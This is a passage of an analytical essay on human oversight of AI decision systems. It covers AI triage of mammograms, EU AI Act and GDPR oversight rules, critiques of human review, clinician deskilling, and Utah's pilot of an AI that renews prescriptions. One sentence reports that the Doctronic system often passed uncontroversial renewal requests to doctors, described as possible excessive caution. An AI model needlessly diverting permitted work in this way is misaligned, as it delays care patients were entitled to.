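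One detail does suggest that the remaining radiologists were useful. The AI put 655 scans in its highest-risk group, and radiologists recalled only 38.9% of those women, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling the other 400 would have increased total recalls by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to have the final decision. But the figure doesn't show how many of those 400 overrides were right, since some of the women may have had cancers that appeared later.

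An American study of AI reading alone supports the same conclusion. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the AI missed few cancers among the scans it rated low-risk, but that on standard mammograms it would have recalled 14% of women at one cut-off and 41.8% at another, compared with 7.2% for radiologists. So radiologists may add little on scans the AI rates low-risk and more on those it flags as suspicious, which fits the general finding that people help most when they concentrate on cases the AI handles badly.

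MASAI's results may not carry over to countries where only one radiologist reads each scan, because the AI has no second reader to replace and can only assist the first. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes a study at Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore in which AI assistance made no significant difference to the number of cancers found or women recalled.

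### Scans that no human reads

A Spanish trial called AITIC, published in March 2026, went further than MASAI by letting the AI clear low-risk scans by itself. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial in detail. Researchers at a screening unit in Córdoba used the same version of Transpara on 31,301 women. The AI cleared the 64% of scans that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. For comparison, every scan also had two separate readings by radiologists without AI.

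The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary double reading, but it also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a relative increase in recalls of no more than 5%, and the strategy exceeded that limit.

Eleven of the cancers that double reading found, or 5.6%, were on scans the AI had cleared. That is about one for every 1,800 cleared scans. Most were subtle, and nine of the 11 were on tomosynthesis scans, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Radiologists did nearly 40,000 readings to find those 11 cancers. They would probably find more by spending that time on the riskier scans, or on another part of the service.

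Every woman in Córdoba also had ordinary double reading, so the trial put nobody at risk from the AI's mistakes. But this meant it couldn't measure how many interval cancers the AI strategy would have left. Double reading caught the 11 cancers on the scans the AI cleared, and any cancers that both strategies missed can't show which is better. The case for AI-only clearing is therefore good but incomplete. A randomised trial like MASAI, but with one group whose low-risk scans no human reads, would settle the question.

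Older data from Norway show similar results. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, researchers used AI to score 99,489 past screening examinations. Clearing examinations that scored 1 to 7 would have cut reading by 71% and missed 3.1% of the cancers that radiologists found. Clearing only those that scored 1 to 5 would have cut reading by 55% and missed 2.2% of those cancers.

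Someone has to choose between cut-offs like these, and a more cautious one can save much less reading time. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated the choice with another AI model and 114,229 American mammograms. One cut-off removed 75% of the reading and missed 121 more cancers than ordinary practice, while a stricter one removed 36% and missed no additional cancers. Both results assume that radiologists with fewer scans to read would catch 30% of the cancers they now miss in those scans, a figure the paper uses only for illustration. Without that assumption, the two cut-offs miss 141 and 30 cancers.

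### When a recall is worthwhile

Even a perfect estimate of a woman's chance of having cancer doesn't settle whether to recall her. Let p be that chance, B the benefit of catching a cancer now instead of later, and C the harm of a needless recall, which includes anxiety, extra tests and sometimes a biopsy. Recalling her brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The recall is worthwhile if the benefit is larger, which means:

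p > C / (B + C)

If catching a cancer is worth 50 times as much as avoiding a needless recall, the threshold for recall is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is worth 20 times as much, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A radiologist using the first ratio should recall a woman whose scan shows a 3% chance of cancer, while one using the second should clear her. They can agree completely about the scan, and later tests can't show which of them chose the right ratio.

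The ratio can also determine whether AI-only clearing is a good idea. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) discusses a Norwegian simulation in which an AI cleared 70% of scans before radiologists saw them. For every 1,000 scans, recalls fell from 32 to 12 and cancers found fell from 6.1 to 5.3. About 19 of the 20 avoided recalls were needless, so the AI prevented about 24 needless recalls for each additional cancer missed. With the same AI accuracy, this makes screening worse if B is 50 times C but better if B is 20 times C, even before counting the radiologists' time.

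In Córdoba, by contrast, the AI strategy recalled roughly 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, or six to seven needless recalls for each extra cancer. By either ratio, the extra cancers would justify the recalls, provided that finding them early helped the women. The strategy failed its recall test because the researchers had set a separate limit on recalls, which finding more cancers could not offset. That limit was also a value judgment, as was the MASAI researchers' decision to tolerate an increase in interval cancers of less than 20%.

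### Who sets the ratio

Hardly anyone states a ratio in practice. Screening programmes set targets for how many women to recall, and radiologists decide case by case within them. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dutch programme aims to recall fewer than 2.5% of women. British guidelines allow up to 7% at a woman's first screen and 3% at later ones. The Dutch target comes largely from a 2005 simulation. Dutch radiologists then recalled about 1% of women, and the simulation suggested they could find significantly more cancers by recalling about 2%.

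We can use such figures to infer how people weigh caught cancers against needless recalls. Van der Waal and colleagues estimate that if a Dutch radiologist recommended recall for five more women per 1,000, she would find 0.14 more cancers, or one for every 36 extra recalls. If she recommended it for five fewer, she would miss 0.27 more cancers, or one for every 19 recalls avoided. They consider the current rate about right. Anyone who agrees is treating a caught cancer as worth between 18 and 35 needless recalls.

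American radiologists behave as if the ratio were much higher. Fan and colleagues use an estimate of 162, which implies recalling any woman whose chance of cancer is above about 0.6%. The estimate is based on the habits of experienced radiologists, on the assumption that those habits already strike the best balance for patients. A radiologist who recalls more women because she fears a lawsuit would raise the estimate, regardless of what her patients want.

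Biopsies do have an explicit convention. Burnside, Chhatwal and Alagoz (2012), in *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?*, note that doctors have traditionally recommended a biopsy when the risk of cancer is above 2%, a rule that began with a few specific situations and spread to all patients. By the formula above, using a 2% threshold means treating the benefit of catching a cancer as 49 times the harm of a needless biopsy.

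Bernstein and colleagues are wary of putting numbers on these values, which they say are hard to define and justify. They would make the cut-off a policy decision that considers patients' preferences, the law, staffing and how much risk an institution will accept. They seem right about who should be involved, but any cut-off implies a ratio, and writing that ratio down at least lets patients and the public object to it.

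When a programme introduces AI, the people who configure the software also help to set the ratio, sometimes without meaning to. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British regional programme where the supplier's cut-off would have recalled 48.3% of women. After the programme adjusted the cut-off to local scans, the figure fell to 13.0%, then roughly tripled when the mammography machines got a software upgrade. Google's screening AI also needed a new cut-off when researchers connected it to 12 British sites, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Monitoring software could do much of the technical work of keeping the cut-off where the programme intended, but deciding where it should be requires a view about B and C.

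An AI could also help choose the ratio by calculating what each option would mean in cancers and recalls, or by asking women how they weigh the two. The programme could also apply a different threshold to each woman. None of this requires radiologists, because their training in reading scans doesn't give them special knowledge of how much anxiety is acceptable to catch one more cancer. But someone with the authority to set the programme's policy still has to adopt a ratio or let each woman choose her own.

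That body may also have to answer for the results. Ciurescu and colleagues argue that when an algorithm replaces a reader, someone must still answer for missed cancers, but that responsibility may shift to someone else. If a programme had used the Córdoba strategy alone, no radiologist would have read the scans of the women with those 11 cancers, so the women could have blamed only the programme that chose the cut-off or the company that supplied the AI. European law already classifies these systems as high-risk and requires monitoring once they are in use.

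## The European Union's rule that a human must oversee

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring people's credit or sorting job applications. Others are high-risk because they belong to a product that already needs outside safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I. This second group includes many medical devices, such as AI that reads mammograms.

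### What Article 14 requires

The main oversight rule is Article 14, which applies to the company that develops the system, known as the provider. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must allow its overseers to:

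- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

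For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve each decision. It also doesn't require anyone to show that results improve when the overseer steps in. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily fit a demand for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but would need an experiment to find out whether the overseer would press it at the right moment. The duty concerning over-reliance is especially weak because people can know about automation bias and still show it.

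The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them. One checker lets 20 through, while two who judge independently let through only four. If the resemblance that caused the system's error also misleads both checkers, the number will be closer to 20. Adding a second checker also means rejecting more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them, one checker rejects 10 in every 100 and two independent checkers reject 19. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

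### Not before December 2027

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

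It also explains a grace period for older systems. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. In 2029, a private clinic could therefore buy a scan-reading system that was never built to meet Article 14. The Commission can limit Article 14 further for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

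The same regulation weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems. So far, evidence on whether the EU's approach works has to come from experiments and older laws.

### When a score is already a decision

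One of those older laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

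The obvious way around Article 22 is to have an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

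The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that people would lack protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, such scoring is forbidden unless one of the exceptions applies, even if the person affected never complains.

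This stops a company from avoiding the law by putting a passive human at the end of the process. But it is harder to apply when the system is very good. Suppose two loan officers each handle 1,000 applicants with low scores and refuse 980 of them. One reads every file and finds good reasons to approve 20 applicants despite their scores. The other barely looks and approves 20 almost at random. Both follow the score equally often, so counting their overrides can't show which officer is deciding. A bank could also encourage its staff to override more to prove they were independent, which would make an accurate system's results worse. A regulator would need to know which cases the officers changed, and why.

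Article 22 may change. The European Commission wants to stop treating it as a ban with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but a Council position does not by itself amend the GDPR.

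### Which purposes survive a better machine

A rule requiring human oversight could serve to make decisions more accurate, protect people's rights, respect their dignity, and give them someone to appeal to. Better AI affects each of these purposes differently.

Accuracy is the most vulnerable reason for human oversight, because overriding a system helps less as the system improves. The power to stop the system remains more useful, since a system that has broken down is no longer more accurate than its overseer. But the overseer still has to notice the breakdown, and few participants in the heart-sound experiment did.

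Protecting rights remains necessary, but a person reviewing one case at a time may be badly placed to do it. Imagine a lender whose AI is right about 97% of 1,000 applicants, compared with 94% for its loan officers. Recent immigrants make up only 50 of the applicants, but ten of the AI's 30 errors are about them. An officer who sees these cases weeks apart will probably not spot the pattern, whereas an analyst comparing error rates between groups might. Even the analyst would have incomplete data, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The GDPR's preamble, which the CJEU quotes, asks companies to use suitable statistical methods to prevent discrimination, so EU law already recognises that a human reviewer isn't enough.

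Dignity would be the most durable reason for human oversight if being judged by a machine were degrading in itself. Article 22 doesn't fit that view well, because it permits fully automated decisions with a person's consent, and also without it when a contract makes them necessary or a law authorises them. Someone who holds this view could reply that the exceptions are wrong, but the law as it stands fits better with the weaker idea that people should be able to make themselves heard.

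I think the best reason for a human role here is that people need someone to appeal to. OQ's complaint was partly that SCHUFA had wrong information about her. Even an excellent scoring system can give a bad answer if its file on an applicant contains someone else's debt. The applicant is likely to know about the mistake, and improving the scoring formula won't reveal it. Appealed decisions are also more likely than usual to contain errors, so the reviewer doesn't have to search through thousands of correct ones. But many people who have been wronged won't appeal, and people can appeal only if they know that a system was involved. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

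A machine could do part of this job by taking the applicant's correction and recalculating her score. But recalculating doesn't help if she objects to the rule itself, for example because it counts a ten-year-old debt. She then needs to reach someone with the power to change the result or the rule. Whether this decision-maker must be human is a harder question in court, where people may have a right to a human judge.

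Article 14 is mostly about catching errors and gives the person affected no right to be heard. Article 22 is partly about hearing people's challenges to decisions, which remains useful however accurate the system is.

### Ben Green's objection

The policy scholar Ben Green is the best-known critic of these rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a human has the final say. When something goes wrong, the blame then shifts from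 the agency and its supplier to the employee overseeing the algorithm.

His evidence for the first claim was experimental. As Sterz and colleagues summarise it, people often fail to notice wrong outputs but also override accurate ones, and remedies such as training have had inconsistent results. In one of the experiments, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. Even participants who saw an algorithm's predictions did worse than the algorithm alone. They couldn't judge its accuracy or their own. Seeing its predictions also pushed their estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones. The participants were members of the public, not judges, so the size of the effect may not carry over to courts.

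There is less systematic evidence that oversight legitimises bad systems, but *State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates how it could. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. If Green is right about how people use such scores, that freedom protects defendants less than the court assumed.

As AI systems become more accurate, one half of Green's objection gets stronger, because it is even less safe to assume that reviewers will catch the remaining mistakes. The other half gets weaker, because using a human as cover for a system does less harm if the system is good. It then matters whether anyone has shown that the system is good, and Green proposes something close to this. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it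 as planned. The public could then review the plan. This would move much of the oversight work from the individual employee to the institution.

His objection doesn't justify simply removing the reviewers, because in the Michigan benefits system described earlier, unreviewed accusations were wrong even more often than reviewed ones.

### Making oversight work

One reply to Green is that oversight can work if the overseer meets the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. Their examples show what each one demands in practice:

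- **Causal power:** a stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer only what they call a "pseudo-option", as does a workplace that ignores her objections.
- **Epistemic access:** her knowledge has to cover both the risk and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** someone watching a fleet of driverless cars may lack this if the job is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.
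- **Fitting intentions:** a racist overseeing university admissions could have the other three and use them to reject applicants the system had rightly ranked highly.

Article 14 meets some of these conditions much better than others. It gives overseers causal power by letting them override or stop the system, and its requirements on understanding and interpretation are meant to give them epistemic access. It does little about intentions or boredom, although the "support" that Article 26 requires could cover some of this. Employers can also undermine good intentions by accident. Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output through for fear that she can't justify changing it. They also describe a hiring manager who is responsible for fairness but whose main job is to pick the strongest candidates. She may neglect fairness whenever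 the two goals seem to conflict.

The four conditions only partly answer Green. They describe what an overseer needs to succeed, but he doubts that real people can meet them. Epistemic access is the hardest to supply when the AI has better judgment, because an overseer who could reliably tell which outputs were wrong would usually know the right answers already. How much access is "sufficient" is deliberately left open because it varies with the setting.

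It may be possible to give the overseer an easier task. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it without a human; otherwise, a human chooses from the set. On some tasks, people have chosen more accurately from such a set than from all the possible answers. However, the 95% is an average across cases, so the system can still settle on a single wrong answer in a case that no human sees.

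Another reply, from Gaube and colleagues, is to stop expecting one person to do everything. Their 2026 framework divides oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's report. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers review many results together and retrain or redesign the system if its performance drifts. In the compliance layer, someone enforces laws and contracts, for instance a hospital officer who uses patients' reports to demand retraining. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so they could adopt this arrangement without a change in the law.

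Some layers depend more than others on human judgment being better than the AI's. A radiologist who corrects single outputs needs to be right where the AI is wrong, but a safety officer can compare the AI's past answers with later diagnoses without being better at reading scans. Dividing the work can let each person assume that someone else is responsible, so the organisation has to assign tasks explicitly, as Gaube and colleagues recommend. They have shown only that organisations can fill in their template, by applying it to several fields, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm. Still, the template addresses Green's point about institutions better than a rule that relies on a single alert employee.

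### Whether overseers stay competent

All of these arrangements need some people who understand the work, and automation can take away the practice that maintains their skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator takes over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest and the operator is least practised. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

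Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of overseers can give a misleading picture of how well oversight works. They learned their skills by doing the job by hand, and the people who replace them won't have that chance. A trial of AI with experienced doctors, such as those who read mammograms in Sweden, therefore can't show how well oversight will work in 20 years. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions because it is better at them, the operator can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall.

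Pilots provide some evidence on which skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for oversight, which depends more on noticing and understanding problems than on manual skill.

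The most widely discussed evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, doctors used AI for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The researchers measured how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

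That rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who get used to AI may become less focused and less motivated when they work without it.

But this was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have been more rushed. After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or working conditions may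 have got worse. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, a habit that might be easier to reverse. I think the study is a good reason to measure deskilling elsewhere, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

A hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them work without AI some of the time. If the AI improves care, however, patients seen without it get worse care so that the doctors can remain good overseers. Practising on old recordings with known outcomes avoids this. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but doesn't require anyone to test whether they remain competent.

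## Prescriptions renewed without a doctor in Utah

European law will require human overseers for many medical AI systems, although in most cases they won't have to approve each decision. In the US, Utah has suspended some of its rules so that an AI system from the company Doctronic can eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Renewing a prescription is among the most routine medical decisions, but a wrong renewal can still badly hurt a patient.

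### How the pilot works

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily relax rules for companies that want to test AI. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. All the parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. It lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

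A renewal takes four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician.
3. It asks whether the medicine still works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests she should have had.
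4. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines, then either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

A renewal costs $4 and lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can renew about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

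Doctors check less of the system's work as the pilot goes on. In the first phase they review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and in the second they review every one afterwards. In the third, the system works independently except for the cases it escalates, and doctors review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients and the second at 1,000. Medical Economics (2026) instead describes a threshold of 250 decisions in each class of drug. Deseret News (2026) reports nine classes, so under that threshold doctors would check at least 2,250 cases in advance.

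Sampling lets doctors estimate how often the system goes wrong without reviewing every renewal, but it can take a long time to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous. Doctors who review a random 5% have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two that month.

To make this legal, the Division agreed not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals without a licence. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician working for Doctronic who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and never deals with the patient. Crootof and colleagues would probably call her a stand-in. An arbitrator who merely signs an award drafted by AI is in a similar position. Utah also exempted the system from the requirement that telehealth providers keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Patients keep their right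 to sue, and Doctronic must cover claims against the AI office and the Division that arise from the pilot.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

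The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That was a reasonable answer for the patients using the system in April, but it can't justify the third phase, when most of those reviews stop. For that phase, the state was relying on its promise that the system would have to prove safe in each phase before moving to the next.

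Officials also reminded the board that its role was advisory. Its members knew more about medicine than the officials who turned them down, but, as Estlund argued, knowing better doesn't by itself give someone the right to decide. Utah's legislature had given that right to the AI office and the Division. Consulting the board earlier would still have been sensible, because the state later acted on some of the members' concerns. By July the state had removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

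### What 97% agreement leaves out

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the data. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most. Excessive caution may be part of the reason. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, said in the summer that the system often passed uncontroversial requests to doctors.

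With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two of the nine drug classes could have reached 250. If the state counts completed renewals, doctors were probably still checking most of them in advance. The results so far would then mainly describe the AI with doctors checking its renewals first, and they can't show how safe it will be without that check.

Doctronic has said that its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. At the launch, the company and state officials cited 99% agreement on renewals, eMarketer reported. The nearest figure in Doctronic's proposal to the state is 99.2%, but that comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals. The study, co-written by the company's chief executive, compared the AI's treatment plans with those of clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports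 that in the pilot's first five months, the AI's decisions generally matched doctors' judgment, but the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own doctors.

The state has since begun its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians. They found 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. This is consistent with the company's figure. If the AI and the doctors agreed on 97% of 600 renewals, they disagreed on 18, and 13 of those could have been dangerous. An agreement rate counts a needless refusal and a dangerous renewal as one disagreement each, so it doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes would do. It can also be too high, because reviewers who see an AI's answer often accept its errors.

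The absence of adverse events is weak evidence too. When something has happened zero times in n independent cases, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

With 600 renewals, that is one in 200. A system that harmed one patient in 200 would still have about a 5% chance of harming nobody in 600 renewals. The rule also holds only if someone notices every harm. Doctronic has to report only the complaints it receives and the bad outcomes it learns of, and a patient who falls after months on the wrong dose may never connect the two.

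None of this suggests that the pilot has been dangerous. In a spring update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst, but acknowledged that the state had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Even without that evidence, Utah has approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines, and Doctronic was in talks with Arizona and Wyoming, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In November, Doctronic still planned to move into other states.

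### Records the system cannot see

A doctor who renews a prescription may know things about the patient that Doctronic's system doesn't. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but not the blood test that found failing kidneys, which matters for patients taking metformin, a common diabetes drug. It also doesn't reliably show that a patient is pregnant, or that a hospital told her last month to stop taking the medicine.

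In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues point out that public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. A patient who doesn't know that her kidneys are failing will give the same answers as one whose kidneys are fine, and the system will treat them alike. A more intelligent model wouldn't help, because the missing context is data and the model would have the same answers to work from.

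In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) accepted that full records would allow better decisions, but replied that many human prescribers don't have them either. Emergency doctors often treat patients they don't know, and telehealth doctors renew medicines for people they have never met. Doctors covering for a colleague work through queues of refill requests, with little time to look at each patient's recent tests. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without asking the prescriber.

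The office acknowledged the limits of this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Old records also matter most in long-term illness, which most of Doctronic's patients have.

A better comparison is with what would happen to the same patients without Doctronic. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are for a medicine the patient should no longer take, and that a doctor would catch 15 of those while the AI catches none. If 200 of the 1,000 patients would otherwise have run out of their medicine, the AI prevents 200 lapses but allows 15 more bad renewals than a doctor would, and that tradeoff may well be worthwhile. If only ten would have run out, it almost certainly isn't. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to reality, because the state doesn't know what kind of patient chooses the service.

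The office considered requiring access to patients' records but feared this would exclude the people the pilot might help most, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and record the reasons of those who decline. It argued that requiring access would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list appears to include some. Nonalgorithmic names two that need blood tests to be safe, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. In its own memorandum, the office proposed requiring recent test results for certain blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

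Connecting the records would also solve only part of the problem, because some of the missing facts aren't in any record. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds their medical history or situation has changed. A patient may have developed high blood pressure or a bleeding ulcer that nobody has looked for. Finding these takes a blood pressure reading or a test, but not necessarily a doctor. A pharmacist could take the reading, and an AI could request the test and refuse to renew the prescription until the result arrived.

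### Explaining, bearing sanctions and giving redress

Even with complete records, the system would sometimes be wrong, and someone would have to answer for its mistakes. Jaiswal and colleagues note that a doctor who makes a bad renewal is a named clinician with a licence, a supervising board and an insurer. With Doctronic, they argue, responsibility is spread among the company, the doctors it hired to check earlier renewals, the state, the pharmacist and the patient, who agreed to the terms of service. But hospitals also involve many parties and still answer for their mistakes. One party can explain the decision while another faces sanctions or provides redress.

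Doctronic has committed to logging every decision point, so it could explain a renewal more fully than a doctor who quickly cleared 60 refill requests and remembers none of them. But it reports to the state, and Utah has excused it from the duty to give patients a medical record, though privacy law still applies and a patient who sues might obtain the log. A reviewing doctor can explain the cases she looked at, but in the third phase no doctor will have looked at most of them. The insurer doesn't owe the patient an explanation. The state can explain why it allowed the pilot, but it would have to ask Doctronic for the log to explain why a particular patient got a particular renewal.

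Sanctions are weaker. Doctronic has no medical licence to lose. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which would remove the company's protection from enforcement. That threat is serious, but carrying it out would be too drastic a response to a single mistake. The Division has promised not to discipline the named prescriber, but that promise probably doesn't protect a doctor who actually reviews a renewal, since she does more than lend her name. An insurer can raise Doctronic's premiums or drop it as a customer, and the legislature can hold officials accountable for approving a bad pilot.

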